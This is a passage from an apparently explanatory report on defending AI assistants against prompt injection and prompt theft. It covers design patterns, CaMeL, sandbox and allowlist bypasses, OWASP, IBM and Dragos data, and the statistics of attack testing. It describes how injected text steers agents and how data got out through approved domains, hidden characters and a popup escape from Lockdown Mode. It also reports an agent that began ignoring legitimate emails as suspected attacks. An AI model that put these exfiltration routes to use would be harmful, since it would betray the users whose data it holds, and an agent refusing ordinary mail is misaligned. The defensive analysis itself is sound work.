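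Users can recreate the trifecta without the vendors' knowledge. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, lets a user add a mail tool from one company and a web tool from another. Even one tool can provide the whole trifecta. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public reports from strangers, open private code, and publish proposed changes where those strangers could see them.

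Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's condition that an agent can send data out, so the rule also covers an injected command to delete records. If an agent needs all three properties in a single session, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

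Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant much like the purchasing manager's. If the bot gives up A, it reads mail only from trusted senders. The purchasing manager would then get no help with a new supplier, and a thief who had taken over an old supplier's mailbox could still inject text. If the bot gives up B, it might run in a test environment, which is safe but useless for a real inbox. If it gives up C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

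Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that letting an assistant send mail only within the organisation prevents exfiltration but not other harm. Injected text could still make the assistant ask a colleague to approve something or ignore a security alert. A reviewer should therefore treat even messages to trusted recipients as actions that can cause harm.

Other products can give up a property more easily. Meta's examples include a web research agent that runs in a browser without the user's logins, and an internal coding agent that reads only material from known authors. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by searching the internet first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because injected text from a web page may still be in the prompt when the agent reads the private files.

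Meta describes the rule as an addition to least privilege and warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail, for example if the user approves a warning without reading it.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and other institutions doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They propose six patterns that give up some generality by restricting what an agent can do. Each pattern leaves an attacker able to do different things.

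| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the data, because the model doesn't read the data |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
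| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text and stores results that the privileged model can use but not open | Change the stored results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined models | Change the values the program handles |
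| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database query |

Map-reduce suits an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files and also sent the mail, an attacker could plant instructions in a file to collect other documents and send them to a stranger. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then at most get the malicious file sent to accounts, which they could also do by submitting a fake invoice.

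Planning before reading any data helps protect a request such as sending today's schedule to the boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address, so an injected calendar entry can put nonsense in the email but can't change who receives it.

The pattern protects the purchasing manager much less. Her assistant's plan would be to read the supplier's email, search the files for what the supplier asks about, and save a draft reply. An injected line can supply the search terms, and the assistant can then follow the plan exactly and still put the highest acceptable price in a draft that is already addressed to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their email example, where hidden instructions make the assistant search for extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The dual-LLM pattern has the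 same gap, because the quarantined model can still write a tampered reply.

They expect a mail assistant to lose little by planning first, because text from outsiders should rarely determine which actions it takes. This is probably right for many requests, but it fits less well when the manager asks the assistant to "deal with" an email that could require a meeting, a refund or no action.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a record of where data came from

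Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to close part of this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness they found in the dual-LLM pattern, which he had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted instructions there, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document to that address even though the injected instructions never reached it.

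CaMeL deals with such a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program for the task in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that the researchers wrote for the purpose, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it and has to return it in a set format, such as an email address.
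4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. The researchers call these labels capabilities. A value that the program derives from another carries that history with it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It may allow an email to a known address and ask the user about an unknown one.

In the example, the interpreter has a record that Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so it doesn't treat the address as trusted just because the quarantined model returned it. No model performs the comparison, so persuasive wording in the notes can't change it.

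The same labels could protect the purchasing manager. If the negotiating memo is open only to the purchasing team, any draft that draws on it inherits the restriction, and the interpreter can stop the draft or warn her that it contains material from the memo. This depends on somebody having labelled the memo properly and on a sensible policy. If the employer marks every file as internal, nearly every useful reply to a supplier will trigger a warning.

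CaMeL also improves privacy because the provider of the privileged model never receives the contents of the mail. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own machine could read the mail. A theft like the one at Fireworks would then expose requests but not the documents they refer to.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested their system, CaMeL, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks such as banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. In a passage that Willison quotes, they write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark, with strong guarantees against unintended actions and exfiltration. They also write that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because users have to write security policies, maintain them and answer the resulting questions. Willison thinks the design is promising but worries about leaving this work to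 users, since he still finds Amazon's access rules hard to work out after two decades in application security.

Later work has found problems in CaMeL's design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for agents that controls where information may flow, with a formally verified interpreter. Its designers built an agent in the language and compared their approach with CaMeL's, which exposed holes in CaMeL's defences. They also found that some kinds of task can't be done unless the developer relaxes the protection, and their language makes the developer state each exception explicitly. The evidence is still narrow, since they used only some of CaMeL's policies and only AgentDojo's banking tasks.

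Another limit of CaMeL is that its policies apply to individual steps and cannot naturally express a rule about a whole run. For example, an employer might require an assistant that cancels a meeting to eventually tell everyone who was invited. *CaMeLoT* (September 2026), a successor to CaMeL, adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, so that developers can check such rules before the program runs.

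### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

Most products on sale use simpler containment. The maker runs the agent's code in a sandbox and lets it contact only approved addresses. Both controls are ordinary software, so a reviewer can test them without the model.

A sandbox can have an outbound channel that its maker doesn't know about. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports one in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. With a single malicious prompt, an attacker could have used it to send a user's messages and uploaded files to the public internet.

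Lists of approved addresses have failed in a more consistent way. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, allowed traffic to a short list of domains that included Anthropic's own. Researchers had the agent upload files there with the attacker's account key, so the attacker could download them later. The default list for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. Salesforce still approved a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it.

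In all these cases, as with Teams in EchoLeak, the agent contacted only approved addresses, but an outsider could read what arrived at one of them. Reviewers should therefore check whether an outsider could receive data at each approved address, either directly or through their own account. They also need to repeat this check, because domains expire and services gain features.

Even a message to the user can leak data. Willison describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message could include external images, which would send data to an attacker when the user opened it.

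OpenAI recommends putting limits as close as possible to the thing they protect. The payment system should enforce the payment limit, and the code repository should reject unsafe changes. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads a planted instruction to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. If the repository blocks both changes and the agent can propose code but not merge it, the attack does little more than waste some of the agent's time.

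### Asking the user first

Many designs leave the hardest decisions to a person, as the mail assistant does with its drafts. Asking the person to confirm an action keeps useful functions available, but people often give too little attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

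Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. The company published the study to justify replacing most confirmations with the classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. But outside the experiment, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which suggests the same problem.

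Willison accepts that the classifier works better than constantly asking for confirmation, but notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that it could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions presented it as a normal part of running the tests. He would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do harm.

People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejected plans were probably turned down for quality, not safety, but the rejections show that people are reading the plans. This supports asking for approval rarely, and only for actions with real consequences. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it will change and where any data will go. The mail assistant could ask for one confirmation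 before sending, showing the recipient and the internal files used in the draft.

The form of the request matters too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a check to be easy on a desktop screen and much harder through a voice assistant. Even an attentive manager could miss data hidden in invisible characters, so the software has to remove those characters before she looks.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a good test of containment because a large company built it for this purpose and researchers then attacked it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It is an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams. It closes routes by which an injection could send data out, but doesn't try to make the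 model more resistant.

With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It doesn't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. Users can't allow network access for code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and code.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists gaps in its protection. The setting doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI recommends against letting even a trusted app write anything that an outsider might see. An injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent every data leak.

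Willison welcomed the setting in June because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings presumably don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

The security company Check Point then found a way around it through the HTML preview, the feature that Parameter's researchers used to take over accounts. The preview ran in a sandbox of nested frames. The Hacker News reports that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox still allowed popups and its restrictions didn't apply to them. Code in the preview could create another frame inside the page, find an unmodified popup function there, and use it to open a window that could send chat data out. In the desktop app, this needed no action by the user. The code could arrive in a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT.

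OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the company made the fix on its servers. Check Point says that it and Parameter found different vulnerabilities in the same component.

The bypass suggests a weakness in how the setting works. Restricting web browsing to stored pages controls what OpenAI's servers contact, but the preview runs on the user's device, which has its own internet connection. EchoLeak's data also left through the program that displayed the answer. A reviewer of such a mode should therefore put a unique phrase in a chat, try every feature that can open, load or display something, and watch for the phrase in traffic from both the servers and the device.

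### Lost functions and fallible code

Critics of containment can object that Lockdown Mode takes away many of the features people pay for, including the agent itself. They can also object that what remains depends on ordinary code, which had a security hole within months. If a maker has to trust ordinary code anyway, critics could argue, it might do better to keep the features and improve the model.

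Supporters can reasonably answer that the popup was an ordinary flaw that OpenAI could repair and retest. To steal data from a chat in Lockdown Mode, an attacker also needed a flaw in the application, whereas a persuasive email might have been enough in a less restricted product. The objection is a reason to review the containment code as carefully as any other security code, as the software-first view recommends. But customers remain exposed until a flaw is fixed, and Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch.

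The objection that containment removes features is harder to answer. The loss matters little in a product that does a narrow job, such as WhatsApp's summaries or a customer-service bot with a fixed set of actions. But a general assistant is useful largely because it combines private data, outside messages and the ability to act, so each restriction removes something its users wanted. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. Users can also bypass the controls. An executive who finds Lockdown Mode too restrictive can switch it off for a single chat, possibly one that contains a confidential file.

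Makers can keep more of a product's usefulness by restricting individual tasks instead of the whole product. The mail assistant could search files freely when the manager is preparing for a meeting, but search only a folder of approved material when it answers an outsider. The manager would occasionally have to add a figure by hand, but the attacker would not be able to get the negotiating memo.

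Some products will still not fit this approach. Meta expects trouble with agents that work in the background, because a request for approval interrupts the work or nobody is there to answer it. It is researching whether another model could give the approval. The agents' safety would then depend again on how well a model resists an attacker who has had time to practise.

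## Which weaknesses lead to breaches

Supporters of each view can cite real cases, but a dozen well-known cases can't settle which weaknesses cause most breaches, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers look hardest at famous products. Three larger bodies of evidence appeared in 2026. OWASP, whose list the University of Illinois team uses for its questions, counted public reports of incidents. IBM published a survey of breached organisations. The security company Dragos planted traceable secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them.

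### OWASP's list and the vote behind it

OWASP (2026) published the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August.

| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Entry | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The product reveals confidential data to someone with no right to it |
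| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, library or service from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | An attacker runs up huge costs or overloads the service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a wrong answer |
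| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users extract standing instructions, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds documents for the model leaks data or returns planted text |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

The ranking rests mainly on a vote among practitioners, as in earlier editions, but for the first time the project also checked the vote against incident data. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. Invicti describes a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify.

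Practitioners' votes differed most from the incident data on two entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list of ten based on incident data alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data.

With these weights, voters can keep an entry at the top almost regardless of the data. If the vote and the data are each scored out of 100, an entry with full marks from the voters and none from the data scores 75. An entry with full marks from the data needs about 67 from the voters to match it. First place therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, and the ranking isn't a record of what causes breaches. Their worry is still evidence, since many of them attack and defend these products for a living and may know of incidents that never became public.

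### What the incident count includes

A vulnerability database records weaknesses that somebody found and reported, whether or not they harmed anyone. EchoLeak would qualify for an entry, although Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data. The theft at Fireworks and the open storage folder at 302.ai probably would not, because neither came from a flawed version of software that other people also run. A count of entries therefore includes many weaknesses that never led to a breach and omits some of the year's larger breaches. It also overrepresents open-source software, because outsiders can read the code and maintainers publish advisories. A company that runs its own assistant can often repair a flaw on its servers without telling anyone.

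Prompt injection fits these databases badly. An advisory normally names the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem, but no version of a product fixes a model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. Sarker and Imran (2026) say it is unclear whether traditional disclosure captures risks of this kind. To investigate, they collected 295 GitHub security advisories that mention language-model components and labelled 100 of them by hand with OWASP's categories.

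Another problem is that some categories name a cause, some a result, and some a condition that makes things worse. When the hidden line in the supplier's email gets the negotiating price into a draft, prompt injection is the cause, excessive agency makes it possible, and sensitive information disclosure is the result. If analysts give each incident only one label, their choice determines which category's count rises. Some prompt injections may therefore be recorded as excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure, which would partly explain prompt injection's low count.

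Misinformation's high count is also a poor indicator of breaches. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent vulnerability, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. The false report wastes the engineer's time but doesn't give anyone unauthorized access to data.

### Do defences keep the count low?

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the argument that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk". The rival explanation is that prompt injection causes fewer breaches than other weaknesses, perhaps because criminals have easier ways in.

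A count of successful attacks doesn't show whether breaches are rare because defences work or because few people attack. Suppose attackers make 10,000 serious injection attempts in a year and defences stop 99% of them, leaving 100 breaches. The databases would look the same if there were no defences and attackers made only 100 attempts, all of them successful. But in the first case, switching off the defences could let through the other 9,900 attempts.

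OWASP's explanation is plausible, since developers do spend heavily on training and filters. But the same explanation could be given for any low count, so it can't by itself justify first place. Teams have fought ordinary web flaws for decades, yet those flaws still fill the databases. The tests of hardened models also make it hard to believe that defences alone keep the number down, because persistent attackers still got through to several of those models. If many criminals were trying seriously, some should have succeeded. Invicti goes further than the quoted passage and reads the low count as proof that the defences work. But the count would also be low if few people attacked, if victims didn't notice, or if analysts filed injections under another heading.

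Several kinds of data could separate the explanations:

- Makers could publish how many injections their filters and permission checks stop in real use, leaving out researchers' tests. OWASP's account predicts many serious attempts to steal data or money, and the rival account predicts few.
- Researchers could compare similar products with and without defences. If defences explain the low count, the undefended products should suffer many more breaches through injection.
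- Security teams could plant a fake key in a document that only an assistant would read. Anyone using the key would reveal a theft that the victim might otherwise miss.
- Investigators with access to the full prompts could establish the cause of a random sample of breaches, which would measure injection's share directly.

Until such data exist, the known cases tend to support the rival explanation. The confirmed thefts in the autumn of 2026 mostly involved stolen or leaked credentials, while the most striking injection attacks on commercial assistants came from researchers. However, using a stolen key leaves a record in an access log, whereas a reply that reveals a confidential price looks like any other reply, so the known cases probably understate injection too.

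### IBM's survey of breached organisations

IBM (2026) starts from breaches, which avoids one weakness of OWASP's data. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 602 organisations about breaches they suffered between March 2025 and February 2026, and IBM sponsored and analysed the work. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads and compromised APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), applications or plug-ins. IBM describes both as weaknesses in the systems around the AI.

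This is the best statistical support for the view that most of the risk is ordinary software risk, but the sample is small. A fifth of 602 is about 120 organisations, so each of the two 27% figures represents roughly 33. In a group of 120, chance alone could move a percentage by about eight points in either direction. The two causes together account for at most 54% of the AI breaches, so at least 46% had some other main cause.

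The categories also aren't limited to ordinary software weaknesses. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that steer an assistant into misusing its mail plug-in, the victim might well report a compromised plug-in.

Respondents also reported the causes of their own breaches, so the survey includes only what their investigators had found. Investigators can easily recognise a storage folder left open to the public, but they struggle to recognise an injection if the company kept no prompts. The survey is therefore biased towards ordinary causes, by an amount that can't be calculated from the answers.

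Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach, so the 20% does not measure a company's chance of having its AI attacked. If one company in ten suffered a breach of any kind in a year, and a fifth of those breaches targeted AI, 2% of all companies would have had a breach that targeted AI. The sample also leaves out companies whose controls worked, so it is a poor guide to which controls prevent breaches.

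According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, IBM's 2025 report found that 13% of organisations had AI-related breaches and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. IBM's announcement of the 2026 results gives no matching figure for access controls. How strongly the 97% supports using these controls depends on how many organisations without an AI breach also lacked them. If that share was 95%, the controls made little visible difference, but if it was 40%, they may have mattered a great deal. A company that has just had a breach is also likely to judge its own controls harshly. The rise in the share of organisations with AI-related breaches, from 13% to more than 20%, could come from worse security or from companies using more AI, which gives attackers more to target.

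IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", at an average cost of $6 million. This means that the attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malware. The victim may not have had a model-backed product.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Dragos didn't need victims to notice anything. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the company put canary tokens into about two million prompts. A canary token is a fake secret that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The experiment ran from July to November 2026 and worked like this:

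1. The researchers wrote prompts that contained unique web links and login details, including keys to accounts on Amazon's cloud service. The keys really worked, but the accounts behind them were empty and logged every action.
2. They sent the prompts to widely used AI services, often through routers, which are companies that pass a customer's request on to another company that runs the model. They marked some requests for zero data retention.
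3. They waited for somebody to open a link or try a key. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, they could match its use to the model, router and privacy setting involved.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how researchers mapped the path that requests took. Each prompt included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. To expose companies further along the path, the researchers also sent slightly faulty requests, which made each router wrap its own error message around the one it received. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes they traced included a system they couldn't identify.

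The experiment uncovered intrusions at three providers, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and further passwords, and attempted to create new users to keep access. The same attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers, because secrets from both turned up on one rented server.

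In the largest case, some of the stolen requests had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them. Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, but if it is right, no promise to delete data after processing could have protected those prompts. In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention.

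Other people read the prompts without breaking in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller of the model, and some sellers had turned on logging. Someone using a Mac on a home connection in France tried to log in to the researchers' servers by manually typing in passwords from two prompts.

Each result supports a different conclusion about who did what.

| What Dragos observed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
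|---|---|---|
| A thief used keys from requests sent to a single provider | Someone copied requests at or near that provider | How the thief got in |
| People on home connections tried passwords from prompts that passed through the marketplace | Sellers' logs exposed the prompts to people who misused them | How many other sellers read prompts without using what they found |
| A Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from over half the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no collection or no retention | The systems extracted the links despite the privacy settings | Whether a person at the lab read the prompts |
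| Someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it | Somebody had kept a full copy, since Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters | Who they were, and whether they were just investigating Dragos's complaint |

An attempt to log in with a stolen key is much stronger evidence of bad intent than a visit to a link, because search features and security scanners open links automatically. One large US provider kept returning to a link for more than two months after a single request.

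### What the providers found afterwards

Dragos did not name the providers. On 22 November, OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers from its service and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, its term for providers' entry points to particular models. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Dragos* that neither company has confirmed whether the three providers OpenRouter removed are the same as Dragos's. The figure of 125 is not a count of leaks, because OpenRouter removed some endpoints as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

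Several providers have since published causes. Together AI's coding agent put an access key into a public code repository, and an outsider used the key to download stored samples of customers' prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the samples included five decoy credentials from security researchers. Cornelißen also lists Phala and Novita. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that staff had not fully secured before putting it into service. At Novita, a routing error sent customers' requests to MiniMax, a Chinese model developer. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said that its security monitoring system collected links from some of the forwarded requests and opened them automatically.

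If these accounts are accurate, the causes were a published key, a poorly secured server, a routing error and an intrusive scanner, and nobody had to fool a model. A model did make the mistake at Together AI, but a program that scans code for keys before publication would probably have caught it, whether a person or a model had written the code.

Dragos found no prompt injection, but its experiment gave attackers no chance to attempt it. Dragos sent its prompts directly to the companies that route requests and run models, and it had no assistant reading strangers' email. Its findings are therefore not evidence that injection is rare.

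There may have been more prompt thefts than the findings show, because a thief who wanted a company's prices or plans would have had no reason to try a cloud key, and reading the rest of the prompt would have triggered nothing. The three breaches also can't be used to estimate how likely any particular supplier is to be leaking, because they are a count rather than a rate.

### Where a review should spend its time

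IBM's survey and Dragos's planted keys used very different methods but revealed much the same weaknesses: interfaces, cloud settings, credentials and suppliers. A review of almost any model-backed product should cover these first. OWASP moved supply chain down a place on its list in August, but its data came from vulnerability databases, which would rarely record a break-in at a supplier. Given the autumn's incidents, reviewers have good reason to spend more time on suppliers than the list suggests.

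None of the three sources measures how many breaches prompt injection causes. A team can choose its next priority without knowing, because limiting permissions helps whether injection causes many breaches or few. If the mail assistant can open only the files a reply needs, both a thief with its key and a stranger whose email fools the model can reach less data. Invicti also finds that the vote and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Limiting permissions is therefore a safer choice than a control that helps only if OWASP is right about injection.

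The time reviewers spend on injection testing should depend on what the product can do. WhatsApp's summaries needed little of this testing once Meta had removed the clickable links. The mail assistant needs much more, even if criminals currently prefer stolen keys, because they could switch to injection as makers block easier attacks.

Reviewers can easily copy Dragos's method. Before release, they can put a traceable key in the test prompts that go to each supplier, and keep sending new keys afterwards. OpenRouter is already adapting the technique for continuous checks on its providers. The maker of a mail assistant could also plant a key in a test mailbox, next to an email containing instructions for the assistant to send the key out. The mailbox would also have to accept email from outsiders, or the test would detect only the maker's own attack.

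## What a test of a model-backed service can show

Suppose the maker of the mail assistant plants the key and the malicious email, asks for a summary of the mailbox, and the assistant doesn't send the key out. With ordinary software, one such test would be nearly enough to show how it handles that input, because the same code usually does the same thing when given the same input, but the mail assistant might send the key out on the next run even with the same input.

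The same prompt can produce different answers because the software usually picks each next token at random from among the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. However, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that some models still produced different outputs at temperature zero.

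The range of inputs is also much wider. A tester can cover a date field fairly well with an empty value, some letters and 31 February, but an email can contain anything people can write, in any language, so there is no list of edge cases to work through.

Retraining a model or rewording its system prompt only makes an attack less likely to work, so a short retest may not show whether the fix helped. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that thirty attempts will all fail even without a fix. If the fault lies in a supplier's model, the product's maker can switch models or limit what the model can reach, but can't correct the weights.

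Ordinary tests still work for most of the product, including logins, file permissions, the separation between customers, the display of drafts, spending limits and the addresses that a sandbox can contact. One useful test replaces the model with a short script that makes the worst tool calls the tester can think of, such as opening another customer's file or writing to an unapproved address. The server should refuse every call, every time. This turns David C's advice to assume that the attacker controls every tool into a repeatable test, and the result stays valid when the supplier changes the model.

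The script can't show how often the real model will misuse access that the manager legitimately has. To find that out, testers have to run the model many times and count the misuses.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

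| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Often every attack in a test fails, and testers want to know how high the true success rate, *p*, could still be. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 300 failures in a row, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that chance below 5%, *p* has to be about 0.05% or lower, and testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row to support that claim.

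The 3/*n* figure is a pessimistic limit rather than a best guess. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead models the unknown *p* with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. Testers start with Beta(α, β) and, after *k* successes in *n* attempts, update it to Beta(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*). If they first consider every value of *p* equally likely (α = β = 1) and then see no successes in 300 attempts, they should expect a 25% chance of at least one success in the next 100. Testers with good reason to expect a low rate from the start would calculate a lower probability.

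### Attempts that differ or affect each other

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real tests break both assumptions.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested whether an agent could be hijacked into performing five malicious tasks, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing files and demanding a ransom. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI reports that the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, the success rate would be almost 100% within ten attempts. The measured rate is lower because the tasks differed greatly, and repetition helps little on a task where the attack hardly ever works.

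Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern. Based on the first-attempt success rate, the formula predicts success rates of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an even sharper split in a jailbreak test that tried 100 variations of each forbidden request. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, and a long tail succeeded rarely. Many never succeeded, so the researchers had to add a separate group with a success rate of exactly zero to make the beta distribution fit their data.

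The same average failure rate can describe very different products. A 1% rate may mean that each of 100 scenarios fails 1% of the time, or that one scenario fails every time and the other 99 never do. With 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would break about 63 scenarios in the first product and one in the second. But in the second product, an attacker who finds the weak scenario needs only one email to succeed. Published averages, such as those that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5.6, don't show which case applies.

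Uneven scenarios also limit what a clean result proves. Where no attempt succeeded, *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an upper limit of 3.6% on the success rate, although each test involved 10,000 attempts. Those attempts covered only 100 different requests, so the limit is the one for about 100 trials (slightly above 3/*n* because the method is stricter). Similarly, 300 runs of one malicious email provide evidence about that email but very little about the next one.

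The developer Fernando Irarrázaval connected an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to an email address and challenged readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, to make it reveal a secret file. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The 3/*n* rule would put the true success rate at 0.05% at most, but the rule assumes independent attempts, and these attempts affected each other.

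That figure overstates how well the agent would resist attacks in ordinary use. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, reports that the agent kept a memory between emails and, around the 500th, noted in it that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. The agent also began skipping emails as probable attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. A real customer's assistant would receive one malicious message among hundreds of ordinary ones, with no such warning. Most senders also tried only a single message, though Irarrázaval considers attacks that build up over a conversation more dangerous.

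The experiment is still decent evidence that a strong model with a 15-line security prompt can withstand casual attackers. Willison takes it as a sign that the AI labs' training works, but he would not deploy a product in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Testers who repeat the experiment should include legitimate emails and check that the agent answers them, because an agent that ignores its email can't leak anything.

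### What happens when the attacker adapts

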